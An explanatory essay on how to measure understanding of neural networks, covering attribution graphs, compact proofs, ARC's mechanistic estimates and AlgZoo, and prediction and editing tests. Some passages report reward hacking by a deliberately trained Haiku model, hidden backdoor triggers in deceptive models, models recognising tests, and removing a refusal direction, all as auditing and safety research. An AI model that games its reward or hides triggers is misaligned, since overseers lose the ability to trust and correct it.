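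Even a graph with no errors would omit something important, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues use a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. This is induction, one of the best-studied behaviours in the field. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War links the answer "B" to the right option but omits the step in which the model determines that 1945 is correct.

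Some newer attribution graphs include attention. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate these graphs, now offers a version for Qwen3-1.7B with separate nodes for attention, based on work by the OpenMOSS group. These nodes come with information about why the model attended where it did. Qwen3-1.7B is much smaller than current commercial models.

The best-known estimate of the method's coverage is informal. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they note that this is hard to quantify. The researchers chose the prompts, which may not represent what users ask, so the figure is weak evidence of how much of Haiku's overall behaviour the method explains. "Satisfying" is also a low standard, because even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

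It can be hard to tell why a prompt belongs to the other three-quarters. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, the researchers found features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", that were active before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing these features made the model end the line with a different word. In the remaining couplets, either Haiku didn't plan the rhyme, so there was nothing to find, or the transcoder has no features for the planned word.

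### From single prompts to a whole model

Several organisations soon reproduced the method on small open models. In an August 2025 joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations counted over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia alone. They describe these graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They also report that error nodes are often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

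Collecting more graphs would therefore not by itself explain the model. Ameisen and colleagues say that the ultimate aim is a circuit whose parts and connections mean the same thing on every input, and that their work falls short of it.

The researchers came closest to explaining a whole behaviour when they studied addition. They ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One set of features handles the last digits, for example, by responding when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Another set estimates the size of the total, and the model combines the two to get the answer. When the researchers looked only at features active on these sums, most of the connections between them made sense.

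This approach doesn't extend easily to everything a model does. Two features can have a strong connection in the weights but never be active together, so the connection has no effect. With millions of features, such connections are common and hard to distinguish from the ones that matter. Ameisen and colleagues weighted each connection by how often its two features are active together. This removed many meaningless connections, but it handles inhibition badly, because when one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together.

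An alternative is to go through a model part by part. In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to describe the role of every attention head in GPT-2 small. But they estimated that at least 90% of the heads do several unrelated things, so a description of a head is not a complete account of it. The inventory also leaves out the MLPs. By 2026 the tools had improved considerably, with transcoders for an 8-billion-parameter model and attention nodes for a smaller one. But their scores still measure how much of a prompt's graph consists of features, not how many of the model's behaviours have been explained.

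### What to count

Part of the difficulty is choosing the denominator.

Prompts are easy to count, but the share explained depends on who chose them. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short passages from a standard collection of text. This avoids hand-picking prompts, but the passages represent that collection and not the conversations people have with an assistant. The researchers also left out tokens that were too easy to predict, which might well have raised the average score without adding anything of interest.

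Tokens are a more precise unit, since each graph explains the choice of one token. A 300-token answer would need 300 graphs. Many would explain the choice of words such as "the", and the decision that mattered might be spread across several other graphs.

Everyone can agree on how many components, such as heads and neurons, a network has. The drawback of counting them, as the GPT-2 inventory shows, is that a component with six jobs gets the same weight as one with a single job, and explaining one of the six jobs may count as success.

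The number of features depends on the transcoder. Anthropic trained versions for Haiku with 300,000 to 30 million features. Interpreting 150,000 features would cover half of the smallest version and 0.5% of the largest. Larger versions also tend to divide a concept more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", expecting to find a feature for saying that word, but no feature was active on all twelve.

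Measuring the share of behaviours explained requires counting behaviours, but there is no list of them. Addition could count as one behaviour, as two (one for the last digit and one for the size), or as 10,000. Someone could raise the share by splitting the behaviours they understand and lumping the rest together. So a claim about the share explained needs a list that was fixed before anyone knew which explanations would succeed.

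A list still leaves open how much each behaviour should count. If $E$ is the set of explained behaviours and $w_b$ is the weight given to behaviour $b$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{b \in E} w_b}{\sum_{b} w_b}$$

Setting every $w_b$ to 1 gives coverage by count. Setting it to the share of requests that involve the behaviour gives coverage by use.

An assistant might have 100 behaviours, with each request triggering exactly one. Twenty common behaviours make up 80% of use, and another 70 occasional ones make up almost all of the rest. The last ten are rare, each occurring once in ten million requests. If researchers have explained only the 20 common behaviours, their coverage is 20% by count, 80% by use, and zero for rare behaviours.

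A developer could truthfully report any of the three figures. Coverage by use is the most relevant to whether an explanation will apply to the next request, but it is also the highest, because researchers tend to start with common behaviours.

### Rare behaviours

The case for putting rare behaviours first is that ordinary testing already finds the common faults. If the assistant handles ten million requests a day, a rare behaviour that happens about once a day has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million random requests. Looking inside the model would be most valuable for these behaviours, especially if they include deceiving the user or helping with an attack.

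They are also the behaviours on which current methods are most likely to fail. A transcoder learns from ordinary text and has a limited number of features, so it may have none for an unusual situation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

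Lindsey and colleagues see "a very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong with a model should only slightly reduce suspicion of it.

A reasonable reply is that researchers can decide which behaviours to explain first by risk rather than frequency, weighting each behaviour by how often it occurs multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose the common and occasional behaviours in the example do one unit of harm on average each time they occur, and the rare ones do ten million. The expected harm per request is then 0.8 units from the common behaviours, 0.2 from the occasional ones and 10 from the rare ones.

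| Behaviours explained | By count | By use | By expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 common ones | 20% | 80% | 7% |
| The common and the 70 occasional ones | 90% | Over 99.999% | 9% |
| The common and the ten rare ones | 30% | 80% | 98% |

Explaining ten well-chosen behaviours achieves far more than explaining 70 others. This supports working on a short list of dangerous behaviours, much as Gao and colleagues suggested for their sparse models.

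But the weights are guesses. If the rare behaviours did 10,000 units of harm instead of ten million, explaining only the common ones would already give 79% coverage by expected harm. The method also leaves any behaviour that nobody has thought of, however dangerous, out of both the numerator and the denominator, so 98% coverage would mean 98% of the expected harm from behaviours people had anticipated.

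How serious this is depends on whether rare behaviours have mechanisms of their own. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues gives some reason to think they don't. They studied a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Features representing these flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no flaw was relevant. When asked about law schools, the model added a reminder to call the emergency services in 42% of samples. Suppressing the features reduced this to 6%.

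So researchers might find the source of an odd behaviour without ever seeing it, by examining which features are always active. But this evidence comes from only one model, and the researchers knew what it had been trained to do. In the same experiment, when the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the always-active features contributed only weakly, and stronger pathways led to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features such as those for herbs. Explaining the general mechanism would therefore have accounted for only a small part of that answer.

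## Deriving a network's performance from its weights

Under the strictest candidate criterion, researchers understand a network when they can work out how well it performs from its weights, without running it on examples and counting the right answers. This criterion requires no list of the network's behaviours. Similarly, a person can calculate from the numbers on two dice that their average total is seven, without rolling them a thousand times to estimate it.

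The weights determine everything the network does, so if an explanation omits a mechanism that matters, the performance deduced from it should be wrong. Researchers don't have to guess beforehand what might be missing or choose a replacement for an ablated activation. A calculation from the weights could also include rare faults that ordinary testing misses.

### Proofs about finding the largest number

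The most literal way to deduce performance is to prove a theorem about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Each proof consists of a program that takes in the weights and returns a number, and an argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. A proof's length is the amount of arithmetic its program does. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no arithmetic, while running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works. Understanding the network should help with proofs between these extremes by showing which cases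 a program can skip.

Gross and colleagues first worked out the algorithm by ordinary means. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one smaller, so if the largest is 40 and the next largest is 37, the 40 gets about 41 times as much weight. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This account makes shorter proofs possible. The head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers is no more harmful than the worst of them alone. A proof therefore only needs to cover inputs with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number (which determines what the head looks for) and one other. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs avoid checking every triple by treating parts of the network separately and assuming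 the worst case for each.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about separate parts, after regrouping terms | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because worst cases can contradict each other. Suppose one part of a network adds $10y$ to the right answer's score and another subtracts $10y$, give or take 0.1, where $y$ is 0 or 1. Together they never lower the score by more than 0.1. The worst case for the first part is $y = 0$ and the worst case for the second is $y = 1$. Adding the two worst cases gives a loss of 10.1, which can't happen because $y$ can't be both 0 and 1. Putting everything that depends on $y$ into one term avoids the contradiction.

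Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a severe kind of ablation, which sets every unexplained part to whatever value does the most damage. The performance a proof can guarantee depends on how good the explanation is. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. These proofs tended to give better guarantees for networks that fit the assumption more closely, though in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 40% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism for accuracy and simplicity together.

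The method also exposed a gap in the explanation that the head "copies the number it attends to," which had looked complete. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying without multiplying out the full tables of weights. They think this is partly because they don't know how the head copies 64 different numbers through a space with only 32 dimensions.

### Why noise blocks short proofs

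Trained weights contain many small irregularities that appear to have no effect, but a proof has to allow for them. The sum of a hundred errors of size 0.1 is typically about 1 if their signs are random, but 10 if they all have the same sign. Without a reason to rule out the second case, the proof must use 10.

The head's attention rule is the product of several tables of weights, and a very simple approximation to the product is accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. This is a serious obstacle for large networks, which have many more layers.

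The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. The problem, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate because nobody has found a pattern that suggests otherwise. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by treating their parts as unrelated until someone points out a relationship and then revising the estimate. It calls this a heuristic explanation.

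In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on the largest-number task. His method roughly follows the 95.3% proof, but estimates the errors where the proof bounds them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. The comparison is slightly inexact, since Wu estimated the average probability the network assigns to the right answer when all the numbers are different. Unlike the proofs, his method gives no guarantee, so an estimate can be too high if the network has structure nobody has noticed.

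### Two ways to grade an estimate

ARC now calls such results mechanistic estimates, meaning estimates of a network's accuracy or loss deduced from its weights. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the rule with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. A rough argument gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at $100/2^n$, because those hundred results alone don't justify changing the estimate for the other inputs. If the network does always output 1, its weights should contain an explanation, which the estimator needs before it can give the right answer.

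A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, an accuracy estimate of 10% is mechanistic but requires no analysis. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, therefore describes two ways to grade estimates.

One compares the squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is $p$, an estimate from $N$ random inputs has an expected squared error of

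$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from a sample of 10,000 typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. To match sampling, a mechanistic method has to be at least as accurate using no more computation than 10,000 runs of the network. A single estimate might be right by luck, so ARC averages over several trained networks, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

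ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always match sampling if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. The first version had a loophole because the advice could contain the answer. The revised version requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network well on average, and the advice is too short to contain all the answers.

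The other test, surprise accounting, sets the standard for full understanding. An event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. The accounts have two entries:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first entry measures everything in the explanation that worked out for no reason. The second measures how unlikely the network's performance still is given the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both entries are in bits, so they can be added.

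ARC demonstrates this with an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
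| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Either a statement or its negation is always true, so nothing remains to explain. The third row hardly improves on the second, which shows that a necessary step towards an explanation can look almost useless on its own.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. If training in effect picked one network out of $2^{40}$ candidates, it supplied 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation with a total surprise of 40 bits or less then leaves no coincidence that training can't account for. By this standard, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

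### Forty bits for ten weights

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of hidden neurons $h$:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a final weight matrix turns the last $h$ into a score for each position. The smallest of the three networks described in the AlgZoo post has two hidden neurons and takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, drawn from a normal distribution. Its task is to pick the smaller one, and it fails about once in 13,000 attempts.

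ARC first rescales the neurons, which changes nothing about the network's behaviour, so that one neuron receives each input with a weight of $+1$ and the other with a weight of $-1$. Let $\Delta$ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. It should be negative when $x_1$ is larger and positive when $x_0$ is larger. The only non-linear step is ReLU, so $\Delta$ is linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and in each of them

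$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with both coefficients positive.

In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end. The coefficients there are unequal, but always in the direction that keeps the sign of $\Delta$ correct. The other two wedges contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the answer has to change. Both neurons are active in these wedges, and the answer changes in exactly the right place only if $a_0 = a_1$. In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to about one part in $2^{11}$.

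The error rate follows from this mismatch. It tilts the boundary by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian in each of the two wedges, so the network is wrong on directions that add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is $2\pi$ radians, and every direction is equally likely, which gives

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

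ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in $W^{hh}$ is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 |
| Agreement to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of the two wedges on the diagonal | 22 |
| Whatever the explanation leaves unexplained | About 0 |
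| **Total** | **40** |

The total could arguably be lowered to 36 bits by dropping the second row. In each outer wedge, the ratio of the two coefficients is the size of one weight in $W^{hh}$, and the first row already includes the comparison of that weight with 1.

A difference of four bits doesn't matter here, but the estimate of how much optimisation selected the network is also a judgement. ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" that optimisation, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but it doesn't measure the optimisation separately. The claim that the network is fully understood is convincing mainly because the explanation is so complete. ARC could even write down a perfect version of the network by hand, with every weight equal to 1 or −1, in which the two neurons compute $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$.

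### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every wedge works when there are six, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. The bits needed to check them would soon exceed the bits in the weights, which is the most information that training could have supplied.

The next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to check several regions at once. The resulting estimates roughly match those from sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, although it is less sure than it was about the smaller one. ARC again built a more accurate network by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

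The 432-weight network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC has identified what five of the neurons do. Two of them together track the largest number so far. One stores the maximum up to the previous step, and the other stores how much the latest number raised it. The remaining three store the largest number so far minus the latest one, but two of them leave a particular recent number out of the maximum. This is useful because when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest.

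ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and designed a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But that network has 22 neurons, and ARC can't match most of the trained network's neurons to them. The remaining 11 are densely connected to one another, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated neurons. None of this yields a good estimate of the 95.3%. ARC has made matching sampling on this network an open challenge. It would consider success on this network and most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough, though full understanding would be even harder.

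Readers of the post have got somewhat further. One found that the activations of four neurons closely fit a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Martin Keane sorted the neurons into groups such as comparators and "wave neurons". He also found that the pattern of active neurons becomes quite stable after a large input. Once that pattern is known, the remaining steps are linear and much easier to analyse. Someone replied encouraging him to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them on examples. ARC had not announced a solution in any post on its website by late September 2026.

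ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied MLPs with random weights and up to 256 neurons per layer. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the means, the covariances and, in versions that use more compute, quantities that measure departures from a normal distribution. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

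The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. With about as much computation as running 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 to within 30%. A set of 5,700 samples would usually contain no cases of such an event.

A random network consists entirely of the kind of noise that the compact proofs could not handle, so this is real progress on one of the two obstacles. The method has no good guarantees for the other obstacle, learned structure. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured component plus a random one, but leave this to future work. ARC has announced a public contest to improve these estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it is also about random networks.

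### Modular addition and its later revisions

Modular addition works like arithmetic on a clock face, so on a twelve-hour clock 9 + 10 = 7. Small networks that learn it are the field's best-known case of apparently complete reverse-engineering, and later work shows what the first account left open.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, and described the algorithm it learned as fully reverse-engineered. The network represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, for a few different frequencies $w$. It then combines the two points with identities such as

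$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

which amounts to adding the angles. The score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, one for each frequency. All the terms reach their maximum together only when $c$ is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that modest changes to the network's design can lead it to learn a different method. Some networks average the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint's direction gives the sum, except when the points are opposite each other. The midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the network depends on its other frequencies for those pairs. The 2023 account of the original network therefore can't be carried over to another network just because both solve the same task, though this finding doesn't refute that account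 for the original network.

The explanation was also incomplete because researchers knew what information went into the MLP and what came out, but had checked the step between mostly by running it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on the compact proofs, tried to prove a bound on that step without evaluating the MLP on every pair of inputs. The search for a short proof led them to a new interpretation of networks that average the points, which years of interest in the same small task had not produced. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose value is the trigonometric function the network needs.

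### Whether understanding requires this much

A natural objection is that people understand many things whose performance they can't calculate. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to work out its fuel consumption from the drawings. Most people can learn what they want to know about the largest-number network from the description "attend to the larger numbers and copy", which is still true even though one of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 28%. Accuracy is also among the easiest things to measure by running a network.

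ARC partly accepts this. In the AlgZoo post, it calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". In *Competing with sampling*, it says the explanations it has in mind might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would read them and produce the estimates. The standard is therefore stricter than ordinary understanding in one respect but more lenient in another, because a network could meet it without anyone having any idea how the network works.

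ARC wants the estimates because sampling is impractical for very rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, and finding it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total. But assuming independence by default is dangerous. If a hidden trigger caused all three conditions together once in a billion runs, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. A deceptive model might contain such a trigger, so the estimate's reliability depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for one.

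ARC also argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully should first be able to understand 432 weights. This seems right as an argument against claims of full understanding, but it has less force against someone who wants to know one thing about a large model, such as where it represents the sign of an answer.

Meeting the standard may also require more than the weights. ARC's networks receive inputs from an exact mathematical distribution, but nobody can deduce from a model's weights what its users will ask. The ARC overview allows samples for learning about the inputs but not about the model, because training may have shaped the model to look good, which isn't a concern for the inputs. The overview also notes that, if most cryptographers are right, someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals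 nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to follow a network's training and record structure as it forms. If that is necessary, outsiders who have only a model's released weights might never meet the standard.

Nobody is close to meeting this criterion for a leading model. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the organisation's executive director, gives the example of simple, randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can deduce the rate from how the model works. The director thinks it very likely that a good explanation exists. He gives less than even odds to the further claim that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about 10% to ARC achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC's approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance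 ARC will know within six to twelve months. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

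## Predicting, editing and auditing the model

ARC hasn't yet managed to deduce the accuracy of a network with 432 weights, so its criterion is unlikely to be usable on commercial models any time soon. Under a more practical criterion, a network is well understood if people who have studied its internals can use what they learned to predict its behaviour on new inputs, change that behaviour without unwanted effects, and find faults that ordinary testing misses.

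Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, editing and prediction among the reasons for studying internals, and this endpoint tests for them directly. People can usually agree on whether an audit found a planted fault, while they can argue indefinitely over what a score of 72% under causal scrubbing means. Researchers can also run such tests on even the largest models before they have a complete explanation of the internals.

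### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Besides having doubts about reconstruction error, the team says that self-repair, such as that by backup heads in GPT-2, prevents ablations from producing clear results. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, call tools and hold long conversations, so an important decision may depend on thousands of sampled tokens rather than a single pass through the network. The team sees no sign that networks designed to be readable will become cheap enough to replace leading models. Those leading models have also begun to do things worth investigating directly, such as recognising when someone is testing them. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

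The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that give feedback on progress towards a larger goal. That goal usually concerns future models, so it can't be studied directly. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful future systems, researchers might try to find a secret aim that others have given a current model, without being told what it is. The team judges a proxy by whether success would make people believe they had come closer to the goal. A lie detector that only responds when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and still miss any competent liar.

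A proxy task can also test an explanation. For example, researchers claimed that a language model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, which anyone with the weights can check.

The team recommends trying prompts and other simple methods first, so someone could succeed at a proxy task without looking at any activations. The team's position is therefore not really a definition of understanding.

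### Forecasting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internals on familiar inputs can be used to predict its behavior on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as properly nested or not. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could classify them all correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The training data contained no strings such as "))((", which distinguish the two rules because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

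The researchers called an attention head hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings, it clearly separated the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But about a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

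They then predicted the rule for held-out models. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule higher than one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Held-back models with familiar training settings | Held-back models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
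| Training settings alone, such as depth | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing a model's training settings helped predict its behaviour more than examining its internals did, unless the settings were new. Running the model on a few strings like "))((" would have worked even better and taken almost no time. Internals help with such predictions mainly when nobody has thought of the inputs on which the model might go wrong. Predicting from internals also requires a set of models whose behaviour researchers already know, which a company with one large model doesn't have.

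Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it. When Li and colleagues forced one type of hierarchical head to spread its attention evenly over all positions, the models with those heads followed the nesting rule more closely. They suggest that these heads may be side effects of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In a second experiment, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions, they found a head that predicted which grammatical rule a model had learned, with a score of 0.76, but ablating it changed almost nothing. An explanation that claimed these heads carry out the rule would be false, even though its predictions would often be right.

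The same experiments show that relying on ablation alone can mislead. Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested the circuit only on familiar strings could therefore have dismissed a mechanism that matters a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

In larger models, causal evidence has been more useful. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used known mechanisms to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when the form of a prompt changed. In one task, the model had to name the indirect object. The proposed algorithm determines whether the answer is the first or the second name, so the researchers found the activations that represent this position on ordinary prompts. In a method they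 call counterfactual simulation, they copied those activations from an unfamiliar prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model then chose the name in the corresponding position, the mechanism was probably intact, so they predicted a correct answer to the unfamiliar prompt.

They compared it with the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its answer, and with a probe trained to predict correctness from activations at the end of the prompt. The table gives results for five of their ten changes, on the same scale as before, and uses the best of several versions of each method.

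| Task | Change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the indirect object | Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is in a range | Another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts | Other worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
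| Following an instruction | Greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, but it led much less consistently on familiar prompts. The probe beat it on the price task by 0.955 to 0.907, and confidence slightly beat it on exam questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism beyond the multiple-choice format.

This is some of the best evidence that knowing a mechanism helps with prediction, because the baselines were reasonable and the prompts were unfamiliar. The method is limited as an endpoint, however, because it works only for the few behaviours whose mechanism someone has already found. It also needs a prompt to start from, so it can flag a probable error but can't identify in advance which prompts will cause errors.

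Gao and colleagues used their sparse model's circuit to correctly predict that long lists would make the model fail. Li and colleagues cite a similar case from 2026, in which researchers inspected a language model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and constructed a "visual illusion" that exploited that weakness.

### Editing facts and behaviour

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known editing method, which changes a single fact, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where the model stores the fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". They added noise to the tokens that name the landmark so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Middle-layer MLP activations at the last token of the landmark's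 name mattered most.

They then treated the MLP's second table of weights, $W$, as a memory. The activations that enter it act as a key $k$, and its output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they found a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the table so that the landmark's key $k^*$ produces it:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(k^*)^\top C^{-1}k^*}$$

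Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, and it reduces the edit's effect on keys that occur often. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which is why people call this a rank-one edit.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by

$$(v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{(k^*)^\top C^{-1}k}{(k^*)^\top C^{-1}k^*}$$

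If $C$ is the identity, both keys have length one, and their overlap is 0.6, the other key's output shifts by 60% of the intended change. So editing a fact about one landmark can affect facts about similar ones. The edit can also change too little, because a question about Seattle's landmarks produces a different key and the model may still list the Space Needle.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether the success of these edits showed where the model stores facts. They edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with where restoring activations had suggested the fact was stored. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often worked well in layers that seemed to play little part in storing the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the fact's apparent location did.

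Both results can be true, because finding the activations that carry a fact is a different problem from finding weights that can override it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for an explanation of how the model produced the original answer.

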